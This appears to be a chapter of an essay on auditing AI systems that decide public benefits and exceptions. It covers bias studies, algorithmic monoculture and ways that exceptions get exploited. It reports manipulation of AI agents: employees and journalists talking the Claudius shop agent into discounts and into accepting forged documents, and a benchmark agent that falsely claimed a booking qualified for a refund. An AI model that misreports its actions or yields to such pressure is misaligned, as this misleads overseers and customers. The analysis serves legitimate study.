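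At temperature zero, changing one fact changed the output in more than 15 percent of documents on average (the paper also gives the figure as about 18 percent). The main text notes that models can vary at temperature zero but reports no reruns of unchanged documents, so part of that rate may be noise. The rate also counts a change of one month the same as a change of ten years.

The evidence on the direction of effects is better. Hu and colleagues compared each document with its own variants and checked whether a fact consistently lengthened or shortened the sentence. In 14 of 15 models, the number of statistically significant effects was higher than chance would explain. With 96 comparisons per model, chance would produce about five at the 5 percent level. This test against chance treats the comparisons as independent, but they all reuse the same documents, so the result is less certain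 than it looks. Where the defendant's sex mattered, models were generally more lenient to women, and where rural household registration mattered, they tended to be harsher to defendants who had it. Both patterns match earlier findings about human courts.

Models that varied more showed fewer significant biases, and the same models showed fewer at a higher temperature. Hu and colleagues suggest that randomness may hide bias. An office couldn't make its decisions fair by raising the temperature, since a bias can remain but be harder to detect in noisier data.

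*Is Artificial Intelligence Fair for All?*, presented at a machine learning conference in 2026, tested six models by having them recommend sentences for defendants whose sexual orientation was varied. Across 3,236 valid outputs, heterosexual defendants received longer sentences on average than LGBTQ defendants. Reminding the models of general legal principles reduced the gap but did not close it. None of the models' explanations mentioned orientation, so an auditor who read only the explanations would have missed the gap. The gap was concentrated in scenarios where the context made orientation salient, and in those scenarios it is harder to be sure that orientation was irrelevant.

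An auditor can't assume that a model's bias will run in the same direction as bias in human institutions. Kline and colleagues found that employers did not significantly penalise membership of an LGBTQ club. Karvonen and Marks found that models favoured Black candidates in hiring tests, the opposite of how employers treated applicants named Lakisha. But the biases of the sentencing models in China resembled those of the courts there. A test that looks only for bias against the expected group would miss some of these results, which is a reason to use a two-sided test.

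### Tests that mislead

Some variants change more than the auditor intended. A name can suggest social class or age as well as race. Bertrand and Mullainathan checked for class using the education of mothers who gave their children each name, and found little sign that class explained their results. The sentence about the neighbour may have a similar flaw. An applicant who mentions the head of the office might seem to be seeking a favour, and the model could be reacting to that. A third version, with a neighbour who works in another department, would help to separate that reaction from the effect the auditor meant to test.

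Noisy text can also create apparent bias. An auditor with 48,000 memos will probably use a second model to mark which ones lean for or against somebody. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (September 2026), Ryu, Lee and colleagues tested four models as judges on 3,822 short passages about two people. Each judge decided whether a passage supported a claim about one person, the other, or neither, first on the clean text and then on the same text with errors added.

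With typos in about 30 percent of the words, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, switched from "neither" to one of the two people 240 times and from one of them to "neither" twice. GPT-5.4 switched 30 times one way and 24 times the other, a difference consistent with chance. The typos biased Llama and gave GPT-5.4 at most a little noise. Ryu and colleagues think a judge needs to take in the whole passage to conclude that it is neutral, while a fragment that is still readable is enough to make it pick a side.

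The passages come from only 42 questions, so Ryu and colleagues repeated the analysis question by question for a mixture of typos, slang and missing punctuation. Llama's switches toward a side outnumbered the others on 41 questions and tied on the other. They did not have people check that the corrupted text kept its meaning, and since many errors fell on names, some switches may have happened because the judge failed to match a misspelled name to a person. Either way, if one group of applicants writes in a second language and makes more spelling mistakes, a judge sensitive to errors could report bias about that group that isn't in the memos. The auditor can guard against this by putting the same errors in both versions and running her judge on clean and damaged copies of the same text.

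Unrepresentative cases distort the size of an effect. Suppose the 200 late forms were all close calls, which make up a tenth of the real caseload, and the neighbour makes no difference to the other cases. The 9-point shift then becomes 0.9 points overall, or 90 people in every 10,000. Those 90 people still got their grants because of where they live, but applying the 9-point shift to the whole caseload would wrongly give 900.

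### Access and records

An outsider can pay to test a model through its API, subject to the provider's terms, some of which restrict benchmarking. These tests show how the model behaves in general. To audit the office that uses it, she also needs the office's instructions to the model, its settings and the documents its software retrieves, which only the office can give her. The model version must also stay available until she finishes.

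An outside tester can run a correspondence test without permission, as researchers did with employers in Boston and Chicago, but the law may limit this. Kline and colleagues note that the legal standing of organisations that send testers to US employers remains unresolved, and it is unclear whether statistics from such a test would be enough to win a case. Sending invented claims to a public grants office could be an offence.

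Logs let an auditor study real decisions instead of invented ones. To rerun a case, she needs the complete text the model received, including retrieved documents and tool results, as well as the model version, settings, time and output. Storing only the applicant's form and the verdict isn't enough, because other text the model received, such as an old e-mail, may have affected the decision.

The EU's AI Act requires some of this for systems it classes as high-risk, including those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits and those that screen job applicants. A home-repair grant may or may not count as an essential benefit. A high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The provider and the organisation using the system must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, so an annual auditor could find half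 of them gone. The provider must also keep the technical documentation for ten years.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. According to a July 2026 National Law Review article, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as benefits and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products.

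Under the Act, the logs are meant to help people spot risks and monitor the system. The Act lists minimum contents only for certain biometric systems, so an office could probably comply with logs that leave out the full prompt. Regulators can demand the logs from a provider, but the Act doesn't give independent researchers that right. An applicant can ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. That would tell the woman with the hospital letter why the office says it refused her, but she could not rerun her case as somebody's neighbour.

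### Reasons and appeals

Courts and public offices had ways of checking decisions long before noise audits existed. Many have to give written reasons, and a person who loses can often appeal to somebody else. Unlike a paired test, an appeal gives the applicant a fresh decision on her own case by someone with the power to reverse the first one. Written reasons give her something to dispute, even if the clerk actually decided on other grounds. If he wrote that her letter lacked a date and it has one, she can win without knowing his motives.

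Appeals are a poor way to find patterns in who gets exceptions, because only people who lose appeal. If an official improperly waives a rule for a neighbour but enforces it against a stranger, the neighbour's waiver never reaches the appeals panel. The stranger doesn't know about it, and if he appeals, the panel sees his file without hers. The decision to refuse him follows the rule, so the panel will probably uphold it.

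An office that uses a model can offer appeals as well as run paired tests. If it keeps the appealed files, auditors will have a good place to look for close calls, because people thought those cases were worth arguing about.

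## When one model decides for everyone

An appeal is useful when the person who hears it may see the case differently. If the grants office sends appeals to another copy of the model that refused them, most applicants will lose again. In a 2024 statement that Willison, a software developer, quotes on his blog, Jason Clinton of Anthropic said that the company loaded the same unchanging model file on tens of thousands of identical servers. Another copy may decide a close case differently by chance, but if the model refuses an application in nearly every run, another copy will almost certainly refuse it too.

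### The same 5 percent

Suppose 1,000 officials each wrongly refuse 5 percent of the people who deserve an exception, and one model also wrongly refuses 5 percent, but always the same people. If 10,000 deserving people apply, each system wrongly refuses about 500. The systems differ when those 500 try again. The woman with the hospital letter can only appeal, but someone who wants a loan or a job can try another bank or employer. The table shows how many people are still refused after one, two and three attempts.

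| Attempts | Officials who err independently | Officials who err only on hard cases | One model everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| 2 | 25 | 250 | 500 |
| 3 | 1 | 125 | 500 |

Assuming that officials' errors are independent overstates how often a second official would correct the first, because some files are hard for everybody. The middle column assumes that 1,000 of the 10,000 files are hard and that each official wrongly refuses half of those and none of the others. A second opinion then corrects half of the wrongful refusals, compared with 95 percent if errors were independent. Real officials probably fall somewhere between these two columns.

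Second opinions also help people who don't deserve an exception. If each official wrongly grants 5 percent of bad requests, independently, somebody who takes a bad request to three offices has a 14 percent chance of success. If every office uses one model with the same error rate, the chance stays at 5 percent.

The officials' errors also cancel out in the city's totals. In the example of the three officials, level noise was 1.63 days. The average penalty of 1,000 such officials would typically be about 0.05 days from the average for all officials of that kind (1.63 ÷ √1,000). If the city instead picks one model from a pool that varies as much, that model will typically be 1.63 days off for everyone. Cancelling errors protects the city's budget but does not help an applicant whose official is two days too harsh.

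Researchers call the use of one algorithm by many decision-makers algorithmic monoculture. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in a 2021 paper, *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, that it can hurt even the organisations that choose the algorithm. When two firms hire from the same pool, an algorithm may rank applicants more accurately than either firm's own staff, so each firm does better by adopting it. But if both adopt it, the second firm to hire gets the algorithm's second choice and loses its own staff's independent judgment. Both firms can end up with worse hires on average than if neither had used the algorithm.

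*Picking on the Same Person*, a 2022 paper by Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, measures the effect on the people being judged by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed independently. In the table, 25 people should lose twice by chance, so the ratio is 10 for the officials who err on hard cases and 20 for the single model. In the paper's experiments, systems that shared training data reliably failed the same people more often. Results for systems built on the same underlying model were mixed and depended on how developers had adapted it.

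### Buying a second model

An office could send appeals to a different company's model, but that helps only if the second model is right where the first is wrong. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested this in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, using 5,003 judgments that people had already made on material such as chemistry answers, learners' essays and chatbot replies. They compared three language models, from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, with two "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text.

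The researchers looked at the cases where a decision model was wrong and most confident. The language models repeated 96.0 percent of these errors made by one decision model, Jev, and 86.5 percent of those made by the other, Perplexity's Decider. If the errors had been independent, the figures would have been 50.3 and 47.9 percent. Larger models from the same three companies repeated the errors too. In the grants example, a second model that repeated 96 percent of the first one's wrong refusals would refuse 480 of the 500 people again. The rate is probably lower for close calls, since the researchers picked the most confident errors.

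"Wrong" here means that an AI judge disagreed with the human raters. Most of the AI judges gave lower ratings than people did, and Rao and Callison-Burch note that this could be because the raters followed conventions that the written criteria left out. If so, models could also miss unwritten exceptions. For example, if the grants clerks have always accepted hospital letters but nobody put the practice in the handbook, every model that reads only the handbook will miss it.

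Rao and Callison-Burch also cite two studies from 2025. Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models and found that the larger, more accurate ones make highly correlated errors, even when different companies built them. Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. A better model should wrongly refuse fewer people, but those it does wrongly refuse may be less likely to get a different answer from another supplier's model. Models also tended to agree in Arbel and Hoffman's contract study.

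### Where models part ways

Models can also disagree widely, and one disagreement that matters for exceptions is about which rules leave room for judgment. A few lines of code can check whether a firm kept its logs for 24 months, but not whether a disclosure was "adequate". If software treats "good cause" as something a fixed check can settle, nobody will weigh the woman's circumstances.

Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, asked four models from three companies to sort 832 such conditions into those that a fixed check can settle and those that need judgment. He measured agreement with kappa, which subtracts chance agreement, as Haldar and Hockenmaier's measure does:

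kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

On clear examples the models were almost unanimous, with kappas of 0.92 to 0.99. On 231 conditions from the EU's AI Act and the rules of FINRA, which regulates American brokers, kappa fell to between 0.20 and 0.50, depending on the pair of models. The lowest figure came from GPT-4o, which called 41 of the conditions checkable, and Llama 3.1, which called 145 checkable. All but two of GPT-4o's 41 were also on Llama's list, so the models agreed on 123 conditions, or 53.2 percent. Two models that assigned labels at random at those rates would agree 41.8 percent of the time, and

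(0.532 − 0.418) ÷ (1 − 0.418) = 0.20

The overlap shows that the two models mostly agree about which conditions are more checkable but set very different thresholds. This resembles level noise among officials. Their rates are so far apart that kappa could not have exceeded 0.23. Rhodes acknowledges that unequal rates push kappa down, so a kappa of 0.20 doesn't mean that the models were sorting almost at random.

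An office still couldn't fix the problem by adjusting for each model's habits, because those habits change with the type of rule. On 73 rules written for AI agents, GPT-4o called 62 checkable and Llama only 48, the reverse of their order on regulatory text. All four models called too many of the agent rules checkable. When all four agreed that a condition was checkable, they were right 97 percent of the time on regulatory text but only 83 percent on the agent rules. An office that trusted a unanimous answer from four models would therefore make more mistakes on rules like these.

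More detailed instructions raised agreement on the regulatory text to kappas of 0.55 to 0.69, but Rhodes found that accuracy dropped from 88.8 to 57.7 percent. A language model assigned the reference labels used to measure accuracy. The low agreement doesn't depend on those labels, and it appeared again on 53 FINRA rules that a person had sorted without seeing the models' answers. The four models are fairly old, but a newer reasoning model that Rhodes added classified even more judgment conditions as checkable (41 percent on regulatory text and 92 percent on agent rules).

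*MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of models for the German public sector, compared disagreement between models with the variation from rerunning one model. Three models scored the same AI-written answers and summaries for qualities such as faithfulness to the source. The standard deviation between the three models was 0.100 to 0.221, depending on the quality. Across ten runs of GPT-4o Mini on the same text, it was 0.043 to 0.054. Dalerci and colleagues conclude that the variance between models is two to four times as large, but that is the ratio of the standard deviations, and the variance is roughly 5 to 17 times as large. An office that tested its model only by rerunning it would miss most of the variation that came from its choice of model.

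The scores differed partly because GPT-4o Mini counted an answer as unfaithful unless the source stated the causal link explicitly, while Llama 3.3 accepted reasonable inferences. GPT-4o Mini gave the lowest faithfulness score on 90 percent of the samples, but its harshness explains only part of the gap, because the models also ranked the samples differently. These were three models scoring other models' writing, and nobody has shown that the ratio is the same for decisions about citizens.

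### Is choosing a model like drawing a judge?

If one city buys a strict model and another buys a lenient one, two people with the same problem, one in each city, will get different outcomes for a reason unrelated to their cases, as defendants do when they draw different judges. Each model's strictness is fairly stable, at least until its supplier updates it.

The comparison fails within a city. A court draws a judge for each case, so two defendants on the same morning can get different treatment, but no single judge, harsh or lenient, sets the pattern for everyone. The office picks one model and gives it every file, like a court that picks one judge each year to hear all its cases. This is fairer between neighbours but riskier for the city, because a model that is too harsh or too lenient affects every case.

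An office can also test several models on its own closed files before it buys one, which courts can't do with judges. A careful office can use the results to avoid a bad model, but an office that wants to save money can use them to pick the model that refuses most. The purchase might look like a technical decision, but it changes who gets exceptions as much as a new rule would. A city that wanted to keep some variety could assign files at random to two models. Outcomes would then depend again on which decider a person happened to get, and if the models share their worst errors, the city would gain little protection.

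### Writing one character for many copies

A company that trains a model has to decide for all its copies at once how much judgment to allow them. *Claude's Constitution* describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from its Claude models, and the company uses it in training. In it, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) compare clear rules with good judgment. Rules are more transparent and predictable, make violations easier to spot, and are harder for manipulators to get around. But they don't anticipate every situation, and following them rigidly can defeat their purpose. Judgment adapts to new cases "at some expense of predictability, transparency, and evaluability".

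Anthropic generally favours judgment in its constitution, and keeps rules for situations where errors would be severe, where individual judgment may not be reliable enough, or where the lack of a firm commitment would invite manipulation. The constitution has seven absolute prohibitions, including one on help with weapons capable of mass casualties. Anthropic accepts that treating these as uncrossable may be a mistake in some cases, but considers the reliability worth it. This is close to Alexander's gap between good decisions and good rules. Anthropic has chosen the rule for a short list of disasters and left most other exceptions to the model. The model would use its judgment on a late form for a home-repair grant, within whatever limits the office sets in its instructions.

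Anthropic also asks the model to imagine the same message arriving from 1,000 different users and to choose the best response to all of them, which makes its decisions "more like *policies* than individual choices". Anthropic's reason is that many people with different intentions send similar messages. Copies of a model also share the same weights, so whatever one copy does with a message, the others will probably do too. A clerk who accepts one doubtful hospital letter makes one exception, but a model that accepts it in effect decides how to treat everyone who sends a similar letter, including people who learn what works by trying repeatedly.

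The constitution also gives scale as one reason for Claude to keep to conventional behaviour and raise concerns before acting on its own. Because Claude operates in so many conversations, Anthropic warns, its errors can "compound or be duplicated across conversations" and may be harder to correct. For the grants office, that would favour a model that passes an unusual file to a person over one that invents a new kind of waiver. Publishing the constitution also gives outsiders a standard for checking every copy of the model. *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic's announcement, argues that publication lets people tell which behaviours the company intended. Anthropic concedes that training may not produce the behaviour the document describes, so auditors still have to test for it.

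### One fault, one repair

The strongest argument for using one model for every decision is that somebody who finds a fault can fix it for everyone. Suppose the model wrongly refuses applicants whose hospital letters are in a foreign language, 20 such people apply each month, and somebody notices after six months. By then the model has wrongly refused 120 people, but the office can add one sentence to the model's instructions and test the new version on old files the same afternoon. If the office kept proper logs, it can also find those 120 people and reopen their cases.

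Suppose instead that officials decide, and 5 percent of them make the same mistake. Together they wrongly refuse one person a month on average, so they would take ten years to refuse 120 people. The mistake may well last that long, because nobody sees enough cases to recognise a pattern. Correcting it means finding and retraining the officials who make it, then watching for it in their replacements. Which system does more harm depends mostly on how long the model's fault goes unnoticed.

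A uniform fault is harder to notice in one respect. When officials disagree, a refused applicant may hear that somebody with the same kind of letter got a grant, and complain. If the model refuses all such applicants, none of them has a successful case to point to. A noise audit would also miss the fault, because there is no disagreement to find. The auditor has to look for the error itself, for example by comparing the refusals with people's decisions on the same files.

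The warning that duplicated errors may be harder to correct can be true even though the model's next decision is easy to change. Reversing six months of refusals is still hard, especially if some of the 120 people have already taken out expensive loans to pay for their roofs.

Fixing a fault by retraining the model is also less precise than changing an instruction. Askell and colleagues report that training a model on even narrow behaviour often has broad effects. They worry that a model trained to always recommend professional help when people discuss their emotions, even when that doesn't serve them, could learn that it cares more about covering itself than about the person. Similarly, a supplier that trains its model to accept foreign-language letters might make it more lenient about other documents. Every office using the model would get both changes, so even offices that never had the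 original problem would have to rerun their own tests.

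## How predictable exceptions can be exploited

Anyone who knows about a fault in a shared model can exploit it at every office that runs the model until someone repairs it. People can profit from faults that wrongly grant exceptions, though not from faults that wrongly refuse them. If outsiders can predict which late forms an office will accept, people with a valid reason, such as a hospital stay, can tell whether it is worth applying, but people without one can also tell which excuse to invent.

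### Rules, standards and guesses

Legal theorists have long discussed this problem as a choice between rules and standards. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes the two by timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, whereas a court or an official decides what a standard requires afterwards. "No grants after 31 March" is a rule, and "good cause" is a standard. Rules take more work to write, but standards take more work to use, because each applicant has to guess what the office will decide and each clerk has to work out what the standard requires. People also tend to follow a rule more closely, since they can easily find out what it requires.

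People who can predict a rule's exceptions can also easily find out how to get around the rule. Suppose a grant handbook accepts late forms from anyone who attended a hospital in the last week of March. A man who realises on 25 March that his builder's estimate won't arrive in time can book a routine scan and apply in April. If the handbook says only "good cause", he can't be sure that the scan will help, so he is more likely to chase the builder. But a woman who missed the deadline because she was in hospital can't be sure of her grant either.

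*Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) describes earlier research which found that published report cards on American hospitals encouraged them to avoid sick patients and seek healthy ones, and that patients as a whole ended up worse off. The hospitals could do this because they knew more about each patient's condition than the analysts who compiled the scores.

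Ederer and colleagues study when it helps to keep people uncertain about how they will be rewarded. In their model, an employer wants a worker to do two tasks, and only the worker knows which is easier for him. If the employer publishes the pay formula, the worker puts too much effort into the easier task. The employer can instead write two formulas, each paying mostly for a different task, and pick one at random without telling the worker which until the work is done. A worker who dislikes risk then splits his effort between the tasks to be safe. The random choice also makes his pay riskier, so the employer has to pay him more.

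In some versions of the model, secrecy works better than every transparent scheme. It does worse if the worker has no private knowledge, or if he isn't risk-averse enough to do the harder task. So secrecy works only on people who have something to lose by guessing wrong. The "good cause" standard can deter the man with the late estimate for the same reason, because he gets one guess and loses his grant if it is wrong.

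A language model weakens that deterrent. An office may write "good cause" into the model's instructions and think of it as a standard, but the weights and instructions largely settle, before anyone applies, how the model will treat a given excuse. In Kaplow's terms, this is closer to an unpublished rule, and anyone who can submit test files can discover it.

### A hundred tries

Someone who fails to get an exception from a clerk with a false story can hardly come back the same day with a different one, because the clerk would remember him and might warn the other clerks. A model usually starts each conversation with no record of the last one, so he can try a new story a minute later. Once a story works on one copy of the model, it will tend to work on every copy, and he can share it with friends or sell it.

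It might seem that randomness protects the office, because nobody can plan around a decision that chance affects. It doesn't, if tries are cheap. If each try has an independent chance p of an improper exception, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each try has a 2 percent chance of success, the probability that at least one of 100 tries succeeds is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87 percent. Half of the people who keep trying will succeed within 35 tries. Cutting the chance per try to 0.1 percent reduces the success rate over 100 tries to about 10 percent, but somebody who uses a script to make 1,000 tries still succeeds 63 percent of the time.

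The calculation depends on the tries being independent. Suppose half of all stories never work and the other half work 4 percent of the time. The average is still 2 percent, but a man who picks one story and repeats it 100 times has a 49 percent chance of succeeding at least once, since he may have picked a story that never works. If he changes the story on each try, his chance goes back up to 87 percent.

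A cheat can profit from random errors as well as from a predictable opening, such as a phrase that always produces a waiver. If random errors grant 2 percent of improper requests, he needs about 50 tries on average for each one granted. Once he finds a predictable opening, every try succeeds for him and for everyone he tells.

The office can reduce noise by taking the majority verdict of three runs, which cuts a 2 percent chance of success per try to about 0.12 percent and the chance of at least one success in 100 tries to 11 percent. The vote does not help against a phrase that always works, so somebody has to find the phrase and change the instructions or the model.

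Removing all the randomness wouldn't protect the office either. If identical files always got identical answers, the man couldn't succeed by resubmitting the same file, but he could still reword it, and rewording alone flips many verdicts in close cases. A wording that worked once would then work every time.

### Free tungsten cubes

The best-known field evidence comes from early 2025, when Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small store in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The model, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers over the office messaging system. Employees talked it into numerous discount codes, and it gave away items ranging from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. When somebody pointed out that an employee discount made little sense because nearly all the customers were Anthropic employees,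 Claudius agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

A clerk who had publicly announced a stricter policy would probably have felt bound by it, at least for a while. Anthropic suspects that training the model as a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests. It also reports that memory was a substantial challenge.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, better tools and a second AI agent as chief executive, which had to approve financial decisions. The number of discounts fell by about 80 percent, and the number of free items halved. But the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits, which cost the shop the full price of an item, while a discount cost only part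 of it. Anthropic points out that both agents ran on the same underlying model and shared many of its blind spots.

Anthropic found that making Claudius follow procedures, such as checking prices and delivery times before quoting them, was among the changes that helped most. Better instructions also reduced the unwise discounts. The size of the improvement is hard to judge because customers had started to tire of pressing for deals. Employees still found other ways to manipulate Claudius, and one convinced it, with no evidence, that a whole department had voted a particular way.

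The next testers, journalists at the Wall Street Journal, were more determined. They had a similar machine in their newsroom for three weeks in late 2025, according to an account by the paper's Joanna Stern that To Vima republished. Claudius was strict while only a few colleagues could message it. Then nearly 70 journalists joined. One sent more than 140 messages and persuaded it to declare everything free for a day, and another cited an invented company rule, after which it cut all its prices to zero. It was soon more than $1,000 in debt. The improved version, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the AI chief executive, resisted for a while, but then a reporter produced forged company documents and both agents accepted them.

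Anthropic and Andon Labs said the model might have lost track of its goals and limits because its context filled up with conversation and history. If so, a model can be vulnerable when it forgets earlier attempts, because people can try again, and also when it keeps everything, because it can lose track of the rule during a long exchange.

The shop's losses overstate the risk to an ordinary business because its customers were trying to break it for fun, with the owner's approval, and the model had fewer safeguards than the public versions. There was also no comparison with a human shopkeeper facing the same 70 journalists for three weeks. Still, the customers stood to gain only a free snack, and people who could win a home-repair grant would have more reason to persist.

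Andon Labs later opened a real shop in San Francisco and put Luna, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, in charge of it and its staff. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026) reports that Luna wrote an attendance policy, lost track of it, and kept on a worker who was late for 17 of 23 shifts, despite months of warnings and extra training. Luna recommended dismissal only after the lab told it to search its memory for its own rules, and people reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Lukas Petersson, the lab's co-founder, said that a human boss would probably have fired the worker much sooner. The worker seems to have benefited from a lapse that nobody had decided on, and nothing in the report suggests that the worker manipulated Luna.

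### Customers with a policy to beat

Researchers test this kind of weakness more systematically with simulated customer service. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) describes τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent has to satisfy a simulated customer while following a written policy. τ-bench scores the final state of the company's database and measures whether the agent behaves consistently over repeated trials. Consistency matters because an agent that follows the policy 98 percent of the time will follow it in eight trials out of eight only 85 percent of the time. According to *PolicyGuide* (2026), the successor, τ²-bench, covers airlines, shops and telecoms, and includes some requests that the agent must refuse.

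*The Agent Knew* (2026) reproduces a case from the airline tasks in which the agent cancelled a booking that met none of the conditions for cancellation. The agent falsely told the customer that the booking qualified for a full refund because the customer had made it within the last 24 hours. An auditor who read only the agent's messages would have seen an ordinary refund under the policy. She would have had to check the booking date to find the improper exception.

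Zhang (2025), in *Language Model Agents Under Attack*, sent five models 100 scripted messages from customers seeking concessions they weren't owed. The models gave way in about 56 percent of airline cases but only 2 to 6 percent of cases in the safest domains, and rates for individual models ranged from 6.5 to 26.5 percent. Zhang counted only the first reply, so the results don't show how often repeated requests would succeed, and two of the five models graded all the replies, including their own. Because each domain had only about ten scripts, the gap between airlines and second-hand sales could partly reflect how well the airline scripts were written.

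Pressure seems to work best where the policy leaves the agent a choice. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) includes 132 customer-service cases with simulated customers who differ in how they talk and how they react to a refusal. In a pilot with one model, the customer's behaviour changed the outcome only when the policy let the agent offer to pass a refused case to a manager. *DRIP-R* (2026) tested agents on ambiguous retail policies. For every model tested, agents with a "very helpful" persona refused requests least often and "direct" agents refused most often. So a company can make its agent easier or harder to exploit by changing the agent's persona, even if the policy stays the same.

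Most of these tests can't show how strictness harms honest customers. τ-bench counts any departure from the policy as an error. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* checks whether an agent gives in to emotional appeals, unverified claims of authority or threats to complain, and treats a refusal that the policy requires as correct. An agent that always refused the customer with the torn shirt would pass. DRIP-R differs because its policies leave the right answer open.

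### The better advocate

A person can also win an exception without lying, by arguing well. In *Judge Dread?*, Suttle (2026) describes experiments he and David Lillis ran on how easily arguments sway AI judges. They had four language models of varying quality write the best arguments for each side of cases that had divided appeal courts in Ireland, England and Wales, and the United States. They then randomly assigned these advocates to the two sides and had other models decide the cases, 24,000 times in all.

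If only the merits mattered, every advocate would win about half the time. In a typical pairing, the stronger advocate won 58 to 71 percent of the time. The strongest beat the weakest between 63 and just over 90 percent of the time, depending on the judge model. The effect was statistically significant for all 20 judge models or set-ups.

These win rates understate how much the advocate matters to a litigant. Suppose the same case goes to the judge twice, with the advocates on opposite sides the second time. If the strong advocate wins a share w of such cases, then changing which side has him moves a litigant's chance of winning by

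2w − 1

on average. That is 26 percentage points for the least persuadable judge model (w = 0.63) and 80 for one at 90 percent. The single-sentence cues that researchers added to stories of everyday quarrels moved verdicts by only a few points.

Suttle stresses that a good judge has to be open to argument, so advocacy should have some effect. Real judges had also disagreed on these cases, and an advocate should matter less when the law is clear. But requests for exceptions are often close calls too. If the grants office's model resembles the persuadable ones, an applicant who can afford a better letter-writer, human or artificial, could gain more from the letter than from the facts. Suttle says nobody knows whether human judges are more or less persuadable in the same situation, because finding out would require experiments on judges.

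### Fewer tries, longer memories

The simplest defence against repeated tries is to limit them. The table compares a man with no excuse, who has a 2 percent chance of getting an exception on each try, with a deserving applicant whose case is borderline enough that the model grants it 70 percent of the time. It assumes the tries are independent.

| Tries allowed | Man with no excuse | Deserving applicant |
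|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 70% |
| 3 | 6% | 97% |
| 10 | 18% | almost 100% |
| 100 | 87% | almost 100% |

Limiting each applicant to three tries gives deserving applicants nearly all the benefit of trying again and denies cheats most of their advantage. The actual benefit to deserving applicants is smaller, because a model's wrongful refusals often repeat from run to run. The limit also works only if the office knows who is applying, since someone with 30 e-mail addresses gets 90 tries. Checking identities would prevent this, but it would also exclude some honest people who lack the right documents, and they may be the ones who most need an exception.

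An office can also give the model a record of earlier attempts so that it can detect a changed story, such as a man claiming a flood on Monday and a hospital stay on Tuesday. But honest people change their stories too. The woman might first write that she was "unwell" and add the hospital letter when she learns that it matters. The model may then treat her as a liar because she gave a better excuse after being refused.

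Memories of other people's cases can also mislead an agent. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a benchmark of errors agents make when learning from stored experience, includes cases where they become too lenient or too strict. An agent may remember giving full refunds for lost parcels and extend them to customers who signed for their goods. Or it may read on a forum that customers who return many items are usually cheating and start refusing those customers automatically. A safer design keeps the count of attempts in ordinary software, which can enforce the limit without giving the model a reason to distrust anyone.

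### Limits that no argument can move

The office can make some decisions without relying on the model's judgment. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes an airline customer who wants to cancel because he booked by accident, which the policy doesn't accept as a reason. He calls it a change of plans, and another customer keeps insisting. Neither tactic should matter, because eligibility depends on facts in the booking record: whether the seat is in business class, whether the customer booked within the last 24 hours, and whether the airline cancelled the flight.

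Such a check would have stopped the false refund in *The Agent Knew*. But checks that look only at the action an agent is about to take miss much of a real policy. *PolicyGuard* (2026) finds that 29 of the 43 requirements in τ²-bench's airline policy depend on the conversation or on an earlier look-up. For example, a check on the action can confirm that a refund doesn't exceed the fare, but not that the customer agreed to it.

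A fixed limit also makes gaming possible again. If the model may grant up to $500 without approval, the office will receive many requests for $499, and some people will split one large claim into four small ones. The limit also restricts people who deserve an exception, such as the customer with the torn shirt. A fixed limit is easiest to justify where an improper exception would do grave harm, and Anthropic's constitution puts its few absolute prohibitions in such areas.

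### Sending exceptions to a person

The office could let the model refuse waivers but have an official review every waiver the model would grant. If 4 percent of 10,000 applications reach that stage and each takes ten minutes, the review takes about 67 hours. A cheat then has to get past both the model and the official, who may notice when several applications contain the same flood story.

An official who reviews only the model's exceptions has to check the underlying records, since the model's stated reason may be false. Her review also brings back the differences between officials that the model removed. She never sees the applicants the model refused, so she can catch improper grants but not wrongful refusals. Over time, this will make the office stricter unless refused applicants can also reach a person.

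Opening that route gives persistent people a reason to keep pressing, as the pilot for *PersonaChatBench* suggests. The office can reduce the pressure by letting everyone who is refused ask for a review once, in writing, instead of leaving the model to decide who has complained enough to deserve one. That will send more weak cases to the official, but she will also see the close cases of people who don't like to complain.

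### Secret criteria and secret checks

Finally, the office can keep its criteria secret. It might accept hospital letters for forms up to ten days late without disclosing that limit. Ederer and colleagues report that *U.S. News* has said it would be less open about its methods because its formula for ranking law schools had led some schools to manipulate their figures.

Keeping the criteria secret may work against people who can try only once, but it hardly works against someone who can try repeatedly. If every answer is a yes or a no, he can find a secret limit between 0 and 31 days in five tries by halving the range each time, because 2⁵ = 32. The woman with the hospital letter doesn't test the grants office this way. If she comes home on 9 April and doesn't know whether nine days is too late, she may not apply, although the office would have paid her. Secrecy therefore does the most harm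 to the people the exception is meant for, and an auditor outside the office can't easily check whether the criteria are fair.

Ederer and colleagues quote a comparison with unseen exams, made by critics of the gaming of English hospital targets. Students know the syllabus but not the questions, so it is safest for them to study all of it. The office can use this better kind of secrecy by publishing the ten-day limit and the need for a hospital letter, and concealing only which letters it will confirm with the hospital.

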